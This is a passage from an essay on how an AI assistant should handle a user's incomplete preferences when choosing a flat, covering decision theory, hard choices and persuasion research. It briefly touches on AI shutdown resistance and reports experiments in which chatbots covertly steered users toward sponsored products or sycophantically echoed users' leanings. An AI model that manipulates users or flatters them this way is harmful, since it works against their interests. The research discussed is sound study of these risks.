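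This gives a rule of precaution: keep A+ instead of moving to a choice between A and B. The rule prevents the two swaps but exposes the user to a longer sequence. Suppose they hold A++ and know that they will receive four offers, in the order A+, A, B+ and B. Accepting an offer ends the sequence, and declining all four leaves them with A++. Working backwards:

- **Fourth offer, B.** The user does not rank B against A++, so they might choose either.
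- **Third offer, B+.** Declining could lead to B, which is worse than B+, and could not lead to anything better than B+. Precaution requires them to accept.
- **Second offer, A.** Declining would now lead to B+, which the user does not rank against A. They might choose either.
- **First offer, A+.** Declining could lead to A, which is worse than A+, and could not lead to anything better than A+. Precaution requires them to accept.

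The user gives up A++ for A+, although they could have kept A++ by declining everything.

Another premise of the argument is that if a person would still hesitate between two options after the first was made slightly worse, they would also still hesitate after some slight worsening of the second. A further premise is that preferences are irrational if they would force a person into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, however unlikely. A designer has less reason to accept this last premise, because how often the situation arises matters a great deal for an assistant.

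Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the user should have a complete ranking, not which one. Any fixed weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would protect them from a series of choices that leaves them worse off.

### Never taking less than one has turned down

Critics reject Step 3. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a user who had given up A+ for B would refuse A.

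The policy also keeps the longer sequence from leaving the user worse off. A user who has declined B+ will not take B, so the fourth offer leaves them with A++. The second offer has no effect, because a user who has declined A+ will not take A. Declining the first offer can then lead only to A++ or B+. A++ is better than A+ and B+ is no worse than A+, so precaution now favours declining.

Thornley also shows that the policy never requires people to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers and their own later choices. Suppose the policy rules out A because the user gave up A+. By transitivity, any flat worse than A is also worse than A+, so the policy rules it out too. The policy could therefore make the user choose a worse flat over a better one only if every available flat were worse than one they had turned down,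 and a person with foresight would not have let that happen.

Thornley disputes a common claim in AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect and worse in none. He examines the theorems people cite and finds that none of them proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and the Complete Class Theorem, which does, assumes that preferences are complete.

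*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the reply into a formal theory and separates two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to take a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also avoids sure losses and missed sure gains that its preferences merely permit. When there is no uncertainty, even an agent that never looks ahead is unexploitable, as long as no chain of weak preferences that contains a strict one leads back to its starting point. Such an agent would refuse to swap A++ for A+. Gustafsson's longer sequence works only against agents that look ahead and apply his rule of precaution.

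The second kind requires an extra rule, which Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent picks a currently acceptable plan that was not worse than any other such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this rule is enough, even under uncertainty.

### Should the past affect the choice?

Under Thornley's policy, the assistant can treat two users with identical preferences differently. If both hold B and A becomes available, it may swap B for A for the user who started with B but must refuse for the one who once held A+. To Gustafsson, the lost A+ is a sunk cost. He admits that his argument would be blocked if rationality required people to stick to a plan unless they prefer to deviate. He denies that it does, because the reason for planning to avoid A was that the user could have had something better, and on Thursday they no longer can. Wlodek Rabinowicz reached a similar view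 in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), arguing that nobody can exploit a person who sticks to a plan but that rationality does not require people to stick to one.

A designer can accept all of this and still build the policy into the assistant, because the policy only has to be permissible. Under it, past choices matter only when the user's preferences don't settle what to do. The user does not prefer A to B, so refusing A in favor of B is no worse by their own preferences. If the assistant follows the policy from the start, the user never ends up trading A+ for A.

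A bolder answer is that an agent can value history itself. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover the whole sequence of states and actions, not just the current state. Gustafsson replies that caring about a past trade for its own sake seems irrational. An assistant doesn't need to settle this, because it can keep a record of past trades even if the user cares only about flats.

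John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Petersen with a different objection, that once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. This matters for Thornley's wider project, which uses gaps in an AI system's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown. Petersen had already considered a similar worry in the article, using the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but at the outset it could have gone to either. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen defends using the options open at the outset to test which ones the agent does not rank above one another.

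For the flats, each side is partly right. After moving from A+ to B, the assistant consistently refuses A, as if the user preferred B. But it may still accept or decline A++, so it has not acquired a complete ranking. Petersen also proves a limit on this narrowing when unforeseen options appear. If the options fall into groups, and the user ranks every pair within a group but no pair across groups, then at least one option from each group stays open. The versions of A and the versions of B form two such groups. Adding a flat like E, which is better than all of them, creates rankings across groups, so the proof does not cover most real listings.

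### A committee with vetoes

An assistant that follows the unanimity rule avoids the loss without any memory. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models incomplete preferences in the same way, as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto a change. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it has. The smallest possible committee has as many members as the order dimension of the preferences. For the user choosing a flat, one member could judge flats at w = 0.3 and the other at w = 0.7. The second would veto swapping A+ for B. No approved swap lowers any member's score, so a series of approved swaps cannot leave the user worse off.

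However, the committee can miss sure gains. Suppose the user lives in flat C, which scores 5 for both space and commute. Flat A is available, and its landlord also owns flat H, which scores 6 for both but is open only to that landlord's existing tenants. The first member vetoes the move to A, because at w = 0.3 A scores 4.5 and C scores 5. The user therefore stays in C, although H scores one point higher at every weight.

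Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, argues that capable members would not let their vetoes block gains they could share. In one example, Alice vetoes a trade that would take one pepper from her and give Bob two mushrooms. Bob vetoes one that would take two mushrooms from him and give Alice three peppers. If they accepted both trades and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would gain a pepper. They could also agree in advance to accept whichever of two equally likely trades came up.

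The second idea works for the flats. Suppose the user holds C, and a coin toss decides whether A or B comes onto the market. If the committee votes after the toss, one member always vetoes the move and the user keeps C, with a score of 5. If the members agree beforehand to accept either flat, both expect 5.5. They could do this by adopting any single weight between 0.4 and 0.6, since C scores lower than both A and B in that range. In this example, the committee gains by agreeing on a completion. Wentworth himself later argued, with David Lorell, that agents with gaps in their preferences play dominated strategies.

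The argument does not show which completion is right. In the dialogue, Wentworth objects that the members' utilities have no common scale, and Soares replies that they can use further information, such as what each considers fair. That example does not carry over to a user's two weights, which have no views on fairness. The members also do not need a completion to get the gain. They need to decide before the toss, and a plan to "take whichever comes" gives the same half point while leaving A and B unranked.

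### Three designs for an assistant

An assistant could remember rejected flats, fix one weight throughout the search, or plan the whole sequence at once. The table compares where the user could end up under each of these designs, under the unanimity rule, and with no safeguard.

| Design | Holds A+, offered B and then A | Holds C, offered A, which leads to H |
|---|---|---|
| Take any undominated flat | A+, B or A | C, A or H |
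| Swap only if every utility agrees | A+ | C |
| Remember rejected flats | A+ or B | C, A or H |
| Fix the weight at 0.5 | A+ | H |
| Plan the whole sequence | A+ or B | A or H |

**Remembering rejected flats** requires a record that every session and agent can read. The record can be short, because anything worse than A is also worse than A+, so a list that includes A+ doesn't need A. Deciding what counts as rejected is harder. Suppose E, which scores 8 for both space and commute, was available last month, but only while the user was travelling. If the assistant listed E as rejected, it would have to refuse A, B, C and H, and the user might end up with nowhere to live. Thornley's guarantee assumes foresight, which a flat-hunter does not have. The assistant should therefore list only flats that the user held or could have taken, and use the list only to choose between flats that the user's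 preferences leave open. It should also delete entries when the user's preferences change. This design is flexible and doesn't require the assistant to invent preferences, but it doesn't help the assistant find H.

**Fixing one weight** takes almost no memory. At 0.5, A+ scores 5.75 and B scores 5.5, so the assistant keeps A+. Every later swap must raise the score, and any flat worse than A+ scores lower, so the user cannot end up with A. But every session must use the same weight. An assistant that used 0.4 on Monday would swap A+ (5.2) for B (6), and if it used 0.6 on Thursday, it would swap B (5) for A (6). The weight also determines what the user gets. An assistant that looks only one step ahead and uses a weight below 0.4 rejects A and never reaches H.

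This design is the least faithful to the user's preferences. If they held B and A+ became available, the assistant would switch them to A+ for a lead of 0.25 points, which they do not see as a reason to switch. It is better to treat the weight as a temporary commitment that the user has agreed to, with an end date, than as something the assistant has learned about them. When the search ends, the assistant should return to the full range of weights from 0.3 to 0.7.

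An assistant that **plans the whole sequence** compares final results instead of single swaps. From A+, the possible results are A+, B and A. The assistant rules out A, picks A+ or B, and keeps to that plan. It also rules out staying in C in the second case. No other design rules out both results without inventing a weight.

Part of the difficulty is computational. Twenty offers to accept or decline give more than a million possible plans. Planners usually avoid comparing them all by using dynamic programming, which works back from the last choice and keeps only the best continuation at each point, but an undecided user may have no best continuation. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes a similar difficulty for decision rules that depart from expected utility, and proposes workable substitutes based on cooperation between a person's successive selves.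 When the offers are known, the assistant can work backwards with a shortlist of undominated flats instead of a single best one. This works because undominated choice is path independent, meaning that discarding dominated options early doesn't change the final shortlist. Thursday's shortlist is A and B, and adding A+ removes A, leaving A+ and B.

The larger drawback of planning is inflexibility, since a plan covers only the offers the assistant can foresee, and most flats come onto the market without warning. For an ordinary search, a record of rejected flats therefore seems the best default, with planning added whenever the assistant knows that one move makes another possible, as with A and H. A fixed weight is better suited to long runs of small decisions that the user does not want to review.

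## Should the assistant help the user make up their mind?

An assistant that remembers rejected flats can protect an undecided user from a bad series of swaps, but the user still has to choose between A and B. The assistant could help them form a preference, but whether it should do so depends partly on why they have none, a question philosophers dispute, and partly on whether it can help without deciding for them.

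### Four explanations of an unranked pair

Suppose the user knows everything about both flats and still ranks neither above the other. Epistemicists think that one flat is better for the user, or that the two are exactly equal, but that the user can't tell which. If the correct weight on space were 0.43, for example, B would be better by 0.7 points. If epistemicists are right, the assistant should supply evidence. But it is hard to see what evidence could show that the correct weight is 0.43 rather than 0.53, or what would make it correct. Wang rejects epistemicism, arguing that Sartre's student would still find his choice hard if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare. An epistemicist can reply that the student still wouldn't know how much each of these matters.

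John Broome thinks "better" is vague in such cases, much as "tall" is vague for people of middling height. On one common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. If each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is one such way, "A is better than B" is neither true nor false, because it holds at some weights and fails at others. Yet "one flat is better, or they are equal" is true, since it holds at every weight. On this view, no further fact settles the case, so the assistant should stop researching and tell the user that they can draw the line where they like. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts that people may settle vague cases arbitrarily but denies that they may settle hard choices this way, and someone choosing between two careers seems to be doing more than deciding how to use a word.

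Chang holds that the options in a hard choice are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of Chang's arguments can be applied to a flat that is like A but scores only 4 for space, which makes B clearly better. If space is added a little at a time, the flat eventually matches A. Chang argues that no single small improvement can make two comparable options incomparable, so A and B must be comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. For the user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, B stops being better when the improved flat's space score passes about 5.1. From then on, an economist would call the two flats incomparable and Chang would call them on a par, and the formal model is consistent with both descriptions.

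In Chang's view, a person can commit to one of two options that are on a par, and the commitment gives them a new reason to choose it. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's example of someone who makes Harry the best partner for them by committing to him. Someone who drifts into a relationship with Harry leaves him on a par with Tom and Dick. On this view, the assistant should point out the hard choice and leave the commitment to the user. But committing to Tom would have created an equally good reason to choose Tom. No reason seems to guide the commitment itself, so it is hard to distinguish from an arbitrary pick that the person later stands by.

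Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. On this view, the user may adopt any ranking that an acceptable weight produces, and the assistant can describe those rankings. This account fits the utility set most closely, but it needs an explanation of "permissible". If the word means only that the user's preferences leave a ranking open, the account restates the user's indecision without explaining it. If it means more, something other than those preferences must make a weight of 0.3 permissible but not a weight of 0.29.

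An assistant can mostly avoid choosing between the four accounts. On all of them, it should first supply any missing facts that might matter. If the user remains undecided, the accounts differ mainly over whether a coin toss is good enough, and this makes little practical difference. Chang says that nothing in how the options relate makes a coin toss permissible, but distinguishes this from outside considerations such as saving time. Chang could therefore accept a coin toss over dinner, as Wang does over a holiday, and both would object to one over a career.

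### Could the assistant deliberate for the user?

Wang defines resolving a hard choice as going from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. People often do this by reconsidering what they want. An assistant can pick a flat by tossing a coin or fixing a weight, but neither counts as resolving the choice. To resolve it, the assistant would have to revise its own objectives, and Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents do this as people do. Wang calls this the resolution problem. Some systems modify their own reward functions to a limited extent, but people designed the methods for their own purposes.

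Suppose an assistant could start with the user's range of weights, deliberate, and settle on 0.65, where A scores 6.25 and B scores 4.75. It would then prefer A while the user still had no preference, so its objectives would no longer match the user's. Wang also worries that such systems would be harder to interpret, and that people may want to decide some trade-offs themselves.

Wang sees a possible case for letting an AI system deliberate for a person when a decision must be made too fast for the person and is too serious to settle at random. A random pick also breaks the link between a system's internal states and its action, which would matter if we wanted to hold AI systems accountable for hard choices. Wang calls that "a big 'if'" and doesn't settle the question. A person looking for a flat usually has time to deliberate, so there is little reason for the assistant to do it for them.

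Chang proposes that AI systems recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for human input. A system might predict what a user would commit to, but in Chang's view it cannot make the commitment. In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compares relying on such a system to always doing what well-meaning parents want. The parents may choose a good career, but the child becomes the person they wanted and gives up some agency.

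Wang objects that Chang does not specify which kind of AI the proposal covers, although a language model can already say that a choice is hard and analyse both sides. Wang also objects that Chang doesn't explain why AI systems must recognise hard choices when people have long accepted older software that cannot. Chang defines hard choices by the reasons an agent responds to, but Wang doubts that any current AI system responds to reasons at all. Wang adds that stopping for input would defeat the purpose of some systems.

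These objections count against Chang's proposal as a general rule for AI, but much less against using it in a flat search. The user has reasons even if the assistant doesn't, and can usually wait. The assistant can also find the hard choices without Chang's theory, by asking about trades and using the small-improvement test. Wang complained that Chang offered no constructive proposal, but Chang now leads a project to build one. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes it as a one-year project using simplified models. The project's recruitment tool would flag hard choices to a hiring committee, whose answers would shape both the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also prototyping an app that identifies a user's hard choice, goes through the values at stake, and asks for a commitment.

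### How people settle hard choices

*Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) models making up one's mind as adding one pair at a time to an incomplete ranking, without withdrawing earlier preferences. For example, the user may start with four options, A, A+, B and C, and only one preference, A+ over A. Twelve complete rankings agree with this preference, and six of them match an acceptable weight. If the user then decides that B is better than A+, B must also rank above A by transitivity, and only four of the twelve remain. The model describes which rankings a person can reach by deliberating, but not why they reach one rather than another.

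How someone asks a question may affect the answer. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already had. In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003), students said whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

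A user can likewise be sure that A+ is better than A without having settled how much extra commuting more space is worth. Some later studies found that arbitrary numbers had much weaker effects, so an assistant shouldn't assume that its first question will determine how the user weighs space against commuting. It should still check whether the user's answers change when it asks about the same trade in the opposite direction.

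The best-known evidence on settling major decisions comes from *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020). Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin, with heads meaning "make the change". The study covers 22,511 tosses. After two months, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to report having made the change than people who got tails. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, the difference was 11 points.

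Levitt estimated that making an important change raised happiness six months later by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. He compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whether or not they obeyed the coin. Those who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on average, and the share who made the change was about 11 percentage points higher. Dividing 0.24 by 0.11 gives the effect on people who changed because of the coin, assuming the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. Levitt found no such effect for less important decisions.

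The participants volunteered, and most heard of the study through *Freakonomics* media. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to consider letting a coin decide. Some may have obeyed the coin to please Levitt. The random toss makes the heads and tails groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them representative of people in general. Only 8,159 of the six-month surveys came back, and the result could be biased if the coin affected who replied.

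Even for these participants, the study provides little evidence about choosing between A and B. It mainly compares making a change with keeping things as they are, and suggests that some people who hesitate are too attached to what they have. Levitt's site also let people toss a coin over which house to buy, and 96 did, but the happiness analysis left out choices between two new options. The site showed each visitor a randomly chosen fact about their decision, as an assistant might, and which fact they saw made no significant difference to what they did. The coin had more influence, although a single fact is a weak test of how evidence affects decisions.

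### How far can a conversation shift the choice?

Recent experiments show that AI can greatly shift people's choices in conversation when it is trying to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read eBooks choose one to receive. They had secretly labelled a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

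| How participants looked for a book | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

The labels did not make a statistically significant difference. When the chatbot hid its intent, fewer than 15% of participants noticed any bias.

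Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people would divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. The study had 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after a chat with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after a chat with another person, and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not significant. People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but it mostly went along with what they wanted. When asked directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, yet its suggestions in conversation averaged £36.70.

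In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and the chatbot then gave 63% more arguments for that side than against it. Chatting still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them more confident that they had chosen what was best for them. Accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer, so part of the shift came from useful information, but greater agreement and confidence on the other tasks do not show that anyone chose better.

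None of these experiments tested whether participants had incomplete preferences, and Conlon and Schwardmann required everyone to state a leaning. Users plausibly resist advice least when they have no preference, because they give nothing up by following it. The large effect on book choices is consistent with this, but the instruction to persuade could also explain it. An experiment could test this by first identifying unranked pairs of options and then randomising which option the assistant recommends.

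There is some evidence that thinking for longer before seeing an AI's answer makes people harder to sway. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed with their first choice. Those who had spent twice as long on that choice were 18% less likely to switch. They may have taken longer because they cared more, so this doesn't prove that a delay would protect an undecided user.

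### When the user agrees afterwards

A user's later approval of a recommendation is not evidence that the advice was good if the advice produced that approval. Suppose the assistant recommends B, and the user comes to care more about commuting and settles on a weight of 0.4. B now beats A by 6 to 5, and the user thinks the advice was right. Had the assistant recommended A, the user might have settled on 0.6 and been equally satisfied.

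Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of the book they had chosen, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. So people whom the chatbot had steered to a randomly sponsored book valued it about as much as others valued theirs. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. An assistant trained to maximise later approval could therefore learn to change what users want instead of helping them get it.

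Welfare economists have looked for a standard that does not depend on any one moment of choice. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed counting x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. These include anything that might sway the choice without changing the options, such as the assistant's recommendation. If the user takes flat A when the assistant recommends A and flat B when it recommends B, neither counts as better than the other. But A+ still counts as better than A, because the user never takes A when A+ is available.

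Under this standard, an assistant is at fault if it talks a user into a flat they would never otherwise choose over another one on offer, provided we exclude choices made under that pressure. If we exclude nothing, no actual choice can count as a mistake, because choosing a flat shows that the person sometimes chooses it over the others. Even with exclusions, the standard doesn't judge most other advice, because it does not rank pairs that the user leaves unranked. Michael Mandler argued in a 2014 article that cautious standards of this kind can count a very large set of outcomes as optimal. If 1,000 users are undecided between A and B, every way of dividing the flats among them counts as optimal, including the one that pays the assistant's owner most.

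Bernheim and Rangel allow us to leave out choices that people made under a misunderstanding. That helps if the assistant lied about the commute. But if we left out every choice that followed a recommendation of B, A might look better merely because we kept the choices that followed a recommendation of A. The standard can also miss that a user has made up their mind. A user who chose A last month and has since carefully settled on B has chosen each over the other, so the flats still count as unranked unless we discard the earlier choice.

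The result often can't be judged, so it makes sense to judge the process as well. One can check whether the assistant's facts were accurate, whether it offered a dominated flat, and whether it pushed users towards whatever its owner preferred. For political views, *DeliberationBench* (2026) suggests comparing the changes that follow a chat with AI to those in earlier deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. No such poll exists for one person's choice of flat, but a developer could recommend flat A to half of a group of undecided, consenting users and flat B to the other half. If both halves approved of the advice equally, their approval would be useless as a measure of its quality.

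### Inform, structure or recommend

The assistant could limit itself to facts, guide the user's thinking, or suggest that the user commit to one of the flats.

| Role | A film or a restaurant | A home or a career |
|---|---|---|
| Inform only | Respects the user's choice, but may take more time than the choice is worth | Closes gaps due to missing facts, but may leave the user stuck |
| Structure the deliberation | Usually too much effort | Helps the user form a preference of their own, though the questions may shape it |
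| Recommend a commitment | Saves time, and a poor pick costs little | Ends a costly delay, but may replace the user's priorities with the assistant's |

For small choices, recommending an option seems best. The assistant can say, "You'd probably be happy with either, so I picked the Thai place at random." Saying the pick was random prevents the user from mistaking it for evidence that the Thai place is better.

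When a user is choosing a home, the assistant should start by informing them, and then offer to structure the deliberation if they are still stuck. Even informing is not neutral, because the assistant selects the facts. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot mostly selected arguments for what users were already leaning towards. The assistant could give equal space to the best case for each flat. It could then ask the user to describe an ordinary working day in each, and to consider swapping flat A for flat B as well as B for A. If the answers depend on the order of the questions, it should tell the user so and not treat the last answer as the true one. Waiting a day before deciding would let the user see whether a new preference lasts.

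A recommendation may still help a user who has done all this and is about to lose both flats. The assistant should make one only if the user asks, and should explain that it is suggesting a priority, such as "If you decide that short journeys matter most this year, I suggest B." The user can then reject that priority, which is harder when the assistant just calls B the better flat.
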